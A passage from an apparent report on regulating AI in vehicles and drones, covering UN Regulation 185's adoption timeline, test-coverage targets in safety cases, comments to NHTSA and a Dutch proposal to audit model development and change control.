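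One of the two UN texts, Regulation No. 185, was still awaiting adoption in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes a paragraph requiring the safety case to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" for test coverage. These targets are numerical, but coverage describes how well the tests represent the conditions of use. A drone could be tested in every listed kind of wind and still crash too often in one of them.

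In January 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, invited comments on the UN draft (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). Consumer Reports (2026) replied that a comparison with a hypothetical human driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also asked for independent assessment of safety cases, and for manufacturers to report the miles driven with the system engaged, because crash counts mean little without them. An auditor would need the same information to calculate E[F]/E[T].

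None of these provisions mentions the training objective, so a reviewer who wants it should ask for it directly. AMLAS-RL offers an example to follow, since it requires the development log to include the reward function and any separate cost function. A Dutch proposal of 22 October 2026, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would go further into development than the rules above. It would regulate AI in vehicles by auditing how companies manage data, develop and verify models, and control changes. These audits could well cover the choice of objective. But the proposal also aims to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update. For the nested drone, a routine update of the weather model raised the failure rate from 0.45% to 4%, so under such a system the company's own change control would have to include recalculating the mission failure probability before each release.
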